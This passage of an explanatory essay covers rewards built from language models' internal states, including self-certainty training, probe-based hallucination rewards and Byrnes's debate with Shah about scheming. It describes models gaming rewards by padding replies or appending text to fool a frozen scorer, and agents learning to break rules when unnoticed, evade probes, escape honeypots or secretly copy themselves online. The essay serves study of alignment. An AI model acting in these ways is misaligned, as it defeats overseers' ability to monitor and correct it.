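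Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the reward in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on checked answers. The model writes several replies to each problem, usually seven in their experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three replies have self-certainties of 2, 3 and 4, they get normalized values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training makes the third reply more likely and the first less likely.

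If all three replies were wrong, a checker would give each of them 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. The third reply would still get the highest reward under self-certainty.

### How it compares with checked answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with ordinary GRPO, which used the known solutions, and with a version that treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved:

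| Test | Before training | Checked answers | Most common answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in mathematics as models rewarded for correct answers, and did better on code, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding self-certainty encourages the model to explain its reasoning more fully, since it scores the whole reply and not just the result.

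However, the advantage on code depends on the training setup. Without the usual penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1, lower than before training. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewarding self-certainty and rewarding checked answers gave almost equal scores, 30.0 and 29.6.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, an even smaller model, solved 0.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems before training and 71.1 per cent afterwards. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from a reward based on its own confidence. Before training, it often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use abilities it already had.

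Self-certainty may also be useful as a first stage of training. A model trained for one pass through the problems with self-certainty as the reward, then one pass with checked answers, scored 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with checked answers. Averaging the two signals did slightly worse than checked answers alone.

### Ways to score well without answering well

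Several similar rewards failed because the model learned an easier way to raise its score than improving its answers. The simplest measure of confidence is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to its whole reply. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens scores −1.05 and a reply of 100 tokens scores −10.5, so the reward favours short replies. When Zhao and colleagues used this reward, the model's replies quickly got shorter and its accuracy fell.

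Dividing a reply's total log-probability by its length creates the opposite problem, because the model can raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a 10-token answer averages −0.5 per token. If the model adds 90 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.06. In one experiment, the model learned to write overly long replies, and training became unstable.

Two 2025 studies, by Shivam Agarwal and colleagues and by Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, had found that rewarding low entropy could improve reasoning without labels. When Zhao and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates. The 3B model at first did about as well with this reward as with self-certainty, but its performance then steadily declined.

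Self-certainty can fail too. When Zhao and colleagues used it directly as a loss, so that training adjusted the weights to increase certainty itself, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Self-certainty worked better as a reward, where it only determines which of the model's replies become more likely.

When self-certainty was computed with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, so the score rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when self-certainty was computed with the model being trained. The frozen version is a behaviour-based reward by the same-history test, so in this case the internal-state reward was harder to exploit.

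### Early gains and later decline

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards on several Qwen models. Performance generally improved for about 20 updates, then eventually fell below where it started. In some runs, training broke down and replies suddenly became very short.

They also examined what had improved. The test required the model to put its final answer in a particular format, and a correct answer in the wrong format did not count. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, the counts were:

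| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The score rose by 28 in the first 20 updates, even though the model found two fewer right answers. It had learned to present its answers properly. By 40 updates, it was finding fewer right answers and the gain in score was almost gone. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but their separate counts add up to 261, and they seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

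Their explanation is that the model goes from too little confidence to too much. At first, it keeps reconsidering its reasoning and may reach its length limit before answering. Training discourages uncertain tokens, including words such as "but" and "wait" that often introduce a change of approach. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. The model then finishes more often, but it is also more likely to continue with a bad first approach.

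This fits their finding that models with high initial entropy benefited most. They mixed the weights of a base model, trained only to predict text, with those of a version trained to follow instructions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved a lot, while those at 0.436 or less hardly improved. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on large amounts of mathematics, was an exception to the later decline and kept improving.

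Zhao and colleagues dispute that the decline is inevitable. They report that Intuitor stayed near its peak for two passes through the data, about 117 updates. The two groups used the same training problems and number of problems per update, and similar numbers of replies, so the difference may come from details such as the prompt or the learning rate. Such details strongly affect Intuitor, which collapsed immediately on larger models until Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more replies.

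Their 3B model also gained most of the benefit early. After 10 updates, Intuitor scored 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. Ordinary GRPO scored lower at that point but continued to improve. However, Intuitor raised an instruction-tuned Llama model's MATH500 score from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent, so Zhang and colleagues' finding that such models benefit little may not apply beyond Qwen.

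### Why confidence can raise accuracy without adding knowledge

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time, and receives the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. In the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, where the model can adjust each answer's probability separately, one update gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}=\pi(y)\,e^{\eta\ln\pi(y)}=\pi(y)^{1+\eta}$$

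where $y$ is the answer and $\eta$ is the size of the update. With $\eta=1$, we square both probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. Rewarding checked answers has a different effect if B is right:

| Updates | Confidence reward: chance of A | Confidence reward: chance of B | Checked answers, B right: chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 64% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 83% |
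| 3 | 96% | 4% | 93% |

The confidence reward makes the model's favourite answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call this *sharpening*. If each question has two possible answers, and the model gives its favourite 60 per cent of the time and that favourite is right on 70 per cent of questions, its accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent. Full sharpening raises this to 70 per cent. The model has learned no new answers, and asking the original model each question many times and taking its most common answer would give the same accuracy. If its favourites were right on only 30 per cent of questions, sharpening would lower its accuracy from 46 to 30 per cent.

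Zhang and colleagues proved that all three of their rewards reduce the model's entropy, though two of the proofs assume this simplified setting. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds that these rewards make models converge toward a sharper version of their initial distribution. Training succeeded at first and later collapsed, with different methods failing in different ways. Training on small datasets prevented the collapse, which makes the approach safer for adapting a model to a particular set of test questions. In that setting, training could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. The two-answer example can't explain this, because it treats each question separately. The number of updates before collapse also predicted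 how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning, so designers could use it to choose which model to train.

Researchers are still trying other signals. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) bases the reward on the size of a gradient, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses internal feedback selectively.

### Curiosity pulls the other way

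A curiosity bonus could counteract sharpening. The simplest one would reverse the sign of the confidence reward, so that a model was rewarded for writing words to which it assigned low probability. With updates half as large as before, each probability is replaced by its square root and then rescaled, so the favourite's probability falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Words such as "wait" would receive more reward because they are often surprising. Without any other reward, though, the model would drift toward random text, because that maximizes surprise.

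Training a language model with a curiosity bonus therefore also requires a reward for good answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* computes the bonus by applying random network distillation to the model's activations, and gets the other reward from checking the model's answers. The bonus could help most when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because a correct answer earns no reward unless the model tries it.

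### Four steps for rewarding factual accuracy

Confidence is a poor reward for factual accuracy because language models often state false claims fluently. Checking a model's claims is slow because someone has to look each one up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire trained probes to do some of this checking. They call their method *reinforcement learning from feature rewards* (RLFR).

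They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the individual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether they were supported. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The method has four steps:

1. **Find the claims.** One probe reads the activations at each token and predicts whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before it.
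2. **Classify them.** A second probe reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that it is a *hallucination*, meaning a claim that the evidence doesn't support. In later tests, the method flagged claims above 0.7.
3. **Propose a correction.** In a separate exchange, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct a flagged claim, and writes a suitable sentence. In one case, the model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected the number to 7.
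4. **Score it.** One probe estimates the probability that a retraction dealt with the error, and another does the same for corrections. The reward is this probability multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma assigns.

The reward probes make mistakes. In examples from Prasad and colleagues, they gave a successful correction a score of 0.941 and a failed one 0.003, but they gave another failed correction 0.785. The probes' main advantage is their lower cost. Running them for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

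### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but most of this depends on running the probes while the trained model answers. Suppose the original model makes 100 false claims over a set of questions:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer of them by itself | 10 | 90 |
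| Corrections inserted into an answer improve what follows | 35 | 55 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 | 42 |

Only the first 10 percentage points, about a sixth of the total, come from a change in how the model answers without help. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't just saying less. It also performed similarly on most standard tests, although its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

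Most of the reduction in hallucinations comes from inserting corrections as the model writes. Once an answer contains a correction, the model is less likely to build on the original error, and it may become more careful in general. Even without training, inserting the original model's corrections where the probes flagged a claim reduced later hallucinations by 24.9 per cent, according to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*. The overall reduction without training was about 31 per cent, more than half of the reduction achieved by the full method.

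The full result also relies on sampling 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to pick the best, which helped only a little. The probes detected 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22 per cent of those, properly retracted 36 per cent, and failed to deal with the other 42 per cent.

Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the final results. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake, and the evaluation would count that mistake as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this concern.

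### The reward probes read a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the learner's text. The reward depends only on that text, so it is behaviour-based.

The probes read a frozen copy of the model because, if they read the learner's own activations, training could teach the learner to change those activations so that the probes classify false claims as true. Goodfire reports that, in one training run, the reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations afterwards, so the copy was no longer needed.

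This protection has limits, since the model trained with Intuitor learned to write text that fooled a frozen copy. RLFR makes this harder by also scoring readability and relevance, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training. People also disagree about whether developers should train on such tools at all.

The probes seem to detect information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 possible corrections for each hallucination, then selected the best using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Goodfire suggests that the model may not treat the task as one that requires strict accuracy, or that its fact-checking may happen in a part of the network with little influence on what it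 writes.

### A robot with a high score and a low success rate

A signal can carry information about a task and still be bad to maximise. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests this with Octo-Base, a neural network that controls a simulated robot. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

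The experiment used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Some of these features tracked which task the robot was doing and how far along it was, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the robot generate several short sequences of actions and carry out the one with the highest score on these features. This raised the score but did not improve success:

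| How the robot chose its actions | Successes in 4 attempts |
|---|---|
| Octo's usual method | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling method | 3 |
| Highest feature score | 1 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 |
| Random choice | 1 |

Four attempts are too few to estimate success rates, and the experiment involved no training. Random choice did equally badly, so the result doesn't show that the features made things worse. Some of the harm may come from the way the robot switched between sequences. The experiment does show that the features were not a useful guide here, even though they contained information about the task.

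### Using internal states to predict the reward

A safer use of internal states is to predict an ordinary reward instead of replacing it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that fewer than 1 per cent of the units in some layers, which they call "value neurons", are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem, even before it starts to answer. When they switched off the top 1 per cent in a single layer, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged across four layers. Switching off random units instead lowered it only to 74.6 per cent. The researchers caution that the chosen units may partly overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

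Despite the name "reward subsystem", these units encode something like the value estimates in the corridor. Rewarding a model for raising these estimates would be like rewarding it for expecting success.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal signals in training without making them the reward. In its method, POISE, the reward is still the checker's 1 or 0. A probe on the model's activations predicts the average reward for each problem, called the *baseline*, and training uses the actual reward minus the baseline. If the probe predicts that the model will solve a problem 80 per cent of the time, a right answer counts as 0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8. This makes learning less erratic, because the model isn't strongly rewarded for solving easy problems.

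The baseline must not depend on the answer it is compared with. If the probe predicted perfectly from an answer's activations whether that answer was right, it would output 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The difference between the reward and the baseline would then always be 0, and the model would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues avoid this by having the model answer each problem twice, independently, and using the activations from each answer to set the baseline for the other. Without this step, the average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

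A baseline set this way can't change which answers training favours on average. If the probe is wrong about a problem, it shifts the results for right and wrong answers by the same expected amount, which makes training noisier but leaves its objective unchanged. An error in RLFR's reward probes, by contrast, changes what the model learns to write.

GRPO estimates the baseline by averaging the rewards for several answers to the same problem. With a budget of 1,024 answers, GRPO covers 128 problems at eight answers each, while POISE covers 512 at two each. Another common approach trains a second large network to estimate values, which roughly doubles the compute, whereas POISE's probe is a simple linear regression.

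Choi and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, code, science and other subjects, and compared POISE with DAPO, a strong version of GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 across 17 tests and DAPO averaged 56.8. On OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 49.9 and 48.0. These gains are modest. Every training task had a checker, and they leave open whether a probe could predict the less consistent grades that people or other models give.

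## Would rewards that read an agent's thoughts make it safer?

Goodfire's probes estimate whether a model's claims are true. A probe might also estimate whether an agent intends to deceive the people overseeing it. Byrnes thinks the reward for a very capable agent may need this kind of input, because a reward based only on outward behaviour can teach the agent the wrong lesson.

### Breaking a rule and getting caught

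In 2025, Byrnes argued that a penalty for lying and stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because overseers can't penalise what they don't notice. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for breaking a rule unnoticed, −10 for breaking it and getting caught, and 0 for obeying it. With a 50% chance of getting caught, breaking the rule has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so the agent does better to obey. If nobody can notice, breaking the rule earns 1, which is more than the agent gets for obeying.

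Now suppose the designer adds a penalty of 10 for the intention to break a rule, and has a way of reading the agent's internal state that never makes a mistake:

| Chance that somebody notices | Expected reward, penalty for noticed breaches only | Expected reward, further penalty for the intention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −14.5 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −10.1 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −9.55 |
| 0% | 1 | −9 |

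Without the penalty for the intention, the agent gains on average from a breach whenever the chance of being noticed is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Raising the penalty for noticed breaches to 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 0.1 per cent but does not deter a breach that nobody can notice. The penalty for the intention makes even that breach a bad choice.

In a simulated grid, the program tracks every object's position, so a designer can penalise every theft. In the real world, overseers have to base the reward on logs, cameras and people's judgements. Byrnes thinks it is impossible for these to catch every breach, including the subtle borderline cases.

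An agent that learns from rewards also has to break a rule sometimes to learn it, and some of those violations will go unnoticed and be rewarded. "Follow the rules" then predicts the reward fairly well, but "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" predicts it better, and training gradually favours the better predictor. Byrnes expects this change to happen in small steps, with flattery gradually turning into manipulation, and leaving out things barely worth mentioning turning into hiding evidence of what the agent did.

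Sincerity can erode in the same way. Suppose an agent gets a reward for making a statement it believes. Eventually it will make the same statement when it is only 95 per cent sure, and it will get the same reward, as it would at 90 per cent. Since the reward depends only on the statement, training gives the agent no reason to keep believing what it says.

### Which agents does the argument cover?

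Byrnes is mainly concerned with what he calls brain-like AGI. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could, for example, found and run a company. The brain-like kind, which nobody has built, would learn a model of the world and a value function, and use both to plan. It could devise a plan it had never tried and judge it by its learned values before any reward arrived to correct those values.

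Byrnes worries that the agent might secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy would gather money and computing power. This would help the agent under almost any reward function. If the agent wanted to win video games, the copy could buy more computing time for it, and if it wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could hire ghostwriters. Byrnes uses *scheming* to mean pretending to be cooperative while looking for such an opportunity. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find a strategy that would work, and he spends most of his essay on reasons an agent might not end up scheming.

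He did not think the argument applied to the language models of 2025, because most of their abilities came from learning to predict text. RLHF only adjusts those abilities, and developers limit how far it can change the weights. If they removed the limit, he would expect the model to produce harmless nonsense, such as "bean" over and over. The argument would apply to language models that got most of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

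RLVR worries him more. He noted that models trained on checked answers had often lied and cheated, but thought it helped that, as far as he knew, they trained in isolated environments. Isolation has since proved less dependable. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models.

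Byrnes's claim is about what an agent would do if it were sure of getting away with it, not whether it would ever get the chance. He compares the agent to a small boy who loves climbing trees and says he would like to climb the highest mountain in the world. His parents can easily keep him off Everest, but to keep him from wanting to climb it, they would have to stop him from ever enjoying a hill or a climbing frame.

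### Can traps change what an agent wants?

Overseers could set traps, known as *honeypots*, in which an agent seems to have a chance to escape but is being watched. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on other methods, but he doubts that punishing an agent for falling into them would stop it from wanting to escape.

Byrnes gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have harshly punished for several escape attempts. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus outside is about to leave for a country that won't send anyone back. If punishment had removed the prisoner's wish to escape, he would sit in the empty prison and wait for the police. Byrnes finds this absurd, because the prisoner has learned which attempts fail and can see that this one won't.

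A trap raises the agent's estimate of how likely a breach is to be noticed in similar situations. It doesn't change the table's reward of 1 for an unnoticed breach, so an agent that can tell traps from real opportunities still has a reason to take the real ones. One critic replied in 2026 that a few failed escapes might leave a prisoner with a lasting belief that escape is hopeless. A similar belief could restrain an agent for a long time, but only until new evidence overturned it.

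Training also won't necessarily favour "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than the version with an exception. Agents already learn exceptions when the reward depends on them. In *Pac-Man*, an agent can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

A designer might instead train a reward model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes expects that an agent that can fool a person could also fool a model of that person's judgements. Such models also often give strange scores to unusual inputs. Penalising everything unusual would discourage the agent from exploiting those scores, but it would also discourage new ideas.

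An agent might also protect its own good motives. Many people never try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it. An agent that already valued honesty might likewise avoid small deceptions because it knew that being rewarded for them would change it. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously, but he points out that the agent would need to have good motives when it was already clever enough to plan for how they might change. He doesn't expect an agent ever to be in that position, because the reward function has errors from the start of training.

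### Short episodes and good enough overseers

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections. The first is that any reward covers actions from a limited period, so training should encourage secret power-seeking only if it pays off within that period. If the reward covers a day's work and a secret copy of the agent needs a month to become useful, training never rewards the agent for making one. Shah wrote that the periods were still short, and he didn't expect power-seeking to pay off within them.

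He would go further and use *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which overseers reward each step by how well they expect it to turn out, and later results don't add to the reward for earlier steps. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents less capable. He also worries that an agent trained for short-term aims could develop long-term ones by accident. Shah answered that this worry shows only that something might go wrong, and Byrnes agreed.

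On the main point, Byrnes replied that an agent can plan further ahead than the period its rewards covered. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. A planner can imagine a distant outcome, find it appealing now, and work toward it. This reply assumes that the agent plans as people do, and Byrnes limited it to brain-like AGI.

Shah's second objection was to Byrnes's view of the overseers. In 2022, the researcher Paul Christiano had written that he was most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes took this to mean AI assistants that help people catch misbehaviour, and objected that the assistants would make mistakes and would themselves be scheming. Shah replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI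 would have perfect abilities and only the helpful ones would have flaws. To avoid scheming assistants, he said, people could start with a human overseer who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next.

Byrnes accepted that this last reply answered what he had written and rewrote the passage, although he doubts the scheme for other reasons. He now grants that good assistants might keep an equally capable agent from moving very far from flattery toward manipulation. But they would still miss some breaches, so the agent would learn that an unnoticed breach is good.

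Shah's argument is about preventing breaches during training, whereas Byrnes's is about what the agent would do later if the chance of being noticed fell to zero. In the numerical example, if Shah's overseers keep that chance above 9 per cent for every breach the agent can find, obeying is the best policy throughout training. An agent that always obeys and one that obeys only when the chance is above 9 per cent then behave identically and earn the same rewards, so the rewards can't determine which of them training produces.

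### A reward for believing that a friend is suffering

People sometimes behave well when nobody could catch them, which suggests to Byrnes that the human brain has a different kind of reward. He imagines a button that would hurt aliens too far away to ever affect him. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of their suffering would itself be as immediately unpleasant as stubbing a toe.

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a mechanism for such rewards. It divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns during a person's life, and a Steering Subsystem, which consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies the rewards. Genes largely fix the Steering Subsystem's circuits in advance, but they can't directly specify a reward for a friend's happiness, because each brain learns its own concepts and the neurons that will represent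 a friend aren't known beforehand. Designers face a similar difficulty when they try to reward a neural network for a concept it has learned by itself.

Fear of spiders is a simpler example. Innate circuits in the brainstem can detect a skittering shape in view and raise an alarm, but they can't detect a spider that someone says is behind you. Byrnes suggests that a *predictor* in the Learning Subsystem learns which thoughts go with the alarm and can then trigger it on its own. Just believing that a spider is near then produces a real negative reward.

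This works only if the predictor doesn't unlearn the connection. Suppose the thought of a nearby spider produces an alarm of 1. If the predictor kept learning while the spider was out of sight, each thought of it would look like a false alarm, and the alarm might halve each time. After five such thoughts it would be about 0.03, so a person could get rid of the alarm by closing their eyes, even with the spider still there. In Byrnes's model, the predictor always affects the reward but learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see.

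He proposes a person-detector that works the same way. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. A predictor learns which thoughts go with these signals, so thinking of an absent friend also switches the detector on. Because the predictor updates only when somebody is present, it doesn't gradually learn to stop responding to thoughts of absent friends.

To get from the thought of a friend to a reward for the friend's feelings takes several more steps:

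1. The person-detector briefly turns attention away from the signals of one's own body.
2. The brain's learned concepts of feelings then settle on whatever fits the friend, such as pain.
3. Another predictor, which learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure, responds to those concepts with a signal of displeasure.
4. Because the person-detector is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as the friend's displeasure and produces a reward.

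Two further quantities determine that reward. One is how far the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is how much seems to be at stake. In a simplified form,

$$r = a\,f\,p$$

where $p$ is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $a$ is the level of arousal. If someone seems to be in pain, with $p=-5$, and $a=1$, the reward is −4 for a fairly close friend with $f=0.8$. For an enemy with $f=-0.8$, it is 4.

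The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks it also makes people want to be liked, because it responds strongly to eye contact, which tends to happen when the other person is thinking about you. An engineer who copied the circuit would have to make sure that the agent classified people as friends, including people unlike those it met in training. Byrnes mentions the risk of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

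Like the pleasure of recognising praise an hour late, this reward depends on what a person has worked out.

### How much does neuroscience support?

This account is a hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls the compassion circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. The third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

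An essay in the magazine Asterisk collects evidence that fits the general picture. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution put many specialised instructions there and left the cortex to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after the mice are reunited. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain may train many separate predictors.

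Songbirds are a well-studied case of a reward that depends on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and the error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Two birds that heard the same teacher but remembered the song differently would get different signals for the same note. A brain can therefore compute a reward from a learned memory, although a memory of a song is much simpler than a belief about someone else's feelings.

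There is less evidence on compassion itself. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free other rats that are trapped, but only those they feel friendly toward. Byrnes points out that a simpler reward could explain this behaviour, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. That reward would be behaviour-based, since the squeak is a sound in the world.

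Nobody has located the person-detector's signal. Byrnes guesses that it comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests finding the brainstem's face detector first, then testing the places it connects to. He also doesn't know exactly where the brain represents the difference between friend and enemy. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" and says testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects.

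People might also refrain from scheming for other reasons. A critic suggested in 2026 that humans mostly deal with about equally capable people, who catch and punish schemers, and that the wish for approval could grow out of a child's simple liking for smiles. On this view, an AI wouldn't need a reward that depends on its thoughts. The distant aliens could never punish anyone, so they are a counterexample to the punishment explanation if most people would share Byrnes's reaction. But an intuition about an imaginary button is weak evidence about how the brain computes rewards. Byrnes claims to have a line of research that nobody has ruled out, not a plan that will work.

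### Can an agent fool an internal signal?

The table assumed that the designer could detect every bad intention. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that Byrnes's argument against behaviour-based rewards still applies if the detector is imperfect. The agent would learn to follow the rules except when both the overseers and the detector would miss a breach.

How serious this is depends on whether the detector's misses are random or systematic. If it misses one bad intention in ten at random, an unnoticed breach has an expected reward of 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8, so the agent still does better by obeying. If it always misses a particular kind of intention, every unnoticed breach of that kind earns 1, and training can reinforce those breaches just as it reinforces the ones that overseers miss.

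Byrnes partly agrees. He says his pessimistic argument applies to at least some internal-state rewards, such as curiosity. He also thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align with its designer's aims.

The earlier example of the agent that watched a noisy screen instead of going through the door shows one way this could happen. A bonus for surprise gives the agent a goal that its designer never wanted for its own sake. An agent that could predict everything in its test environment would have a reason to look for a way out. The bonus depends on the agent's predictions and is the same whether its intentions are good or bad. Whether a reward based on an internal state makes an agent safer depends on which state it is and what the reward encourages the agent to do about it.

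Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) and Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who write about AI risk, argue that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts can make the detector less reliable, so people lose a tool they need to find out what the model is doing. Mowshowitz calls training on such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique".

### Learning beliefs and desires separately

Byrnes thinks the warning is right about language models, and that the obvious ways of training them on such detectors are almost certainly a very bad idea. The exception would be a detector thorough enough to catch every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he believes the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem, and his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) explains how.

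Byrnes's explanation relies on a difference between beliefs and desires. Wanting your wallet to be full doesn't make you expect to find money in it when you have just seen that it is empty. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and it updates beliefs using prediction errors and desires using rewards. A language model has no such division built in. After it has learned to predict text, it writes the words it predicts, so predicting a word and choosing it are the same operation.

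As a rough model, Byrnes treats desires as weights on beliefs. Suppose an agent considers stealing some money, and its beliefs represent the plan by two activations, $b_{\text{theft}}=1$ and $b_{\text{gain}}=1$. The appeal of the plan is

$$w_{\text{theft}}\,b_{\text{theft}}+w_{\text{gain}}\,b_{\text{gain}}$$

The weights start at 0 for theft and 1 for gain, so the plan to steal has an appeal of 1. A detector reads the theft activation and takes 10 off the reward, so stealing earns −9, while an honest gain, with a theft activation of 0, still earns 1. Weights of −10 for theft and 1 for gain predict both rewards correctly. Once the agent has learned them, it finds theft repellent and honest gain as appealing as before. The theft activation is still 1, because the reward changed only the weights, so the detector can still read it as accurately as it did at the start.

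On 13 February, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. An agent might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. The reward wouldn't directly create the second plan, but if the agent happened to try it, the plan would earn more and the agent would use it more often. A plan that only partly escaped the detector could also earn a little more and lead the agent toward one that escaped completely. Byrnes still thinks this setup is much less obviously doomed than the same kind of training in a language model, because the reward can't change the agent's beliefs to whatever would earn more.

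Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what an agent does and pays attention to, and therefore what it learns. A person who hates the thought of a friend's suffering may help the friend, or may avoid hearing the news, which is a mild form of the delusion box. Byrnes acknowledges that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than they look in theory.

One reader suggested that the human system might be robust because an accurate understanding of other people is useful for so much else. Byrnes answered that this usefulness doesn't solve the problem, since the understanding could remain accurate while the reward stopped responding to it. As an example, he conjectures that some autistic adults find their innate reaction to another person's anger so overwhelming that they learned in early childhood to avoid setting it off. They still understand that the person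 is angry.

### Could developers build the separation into a neural network?

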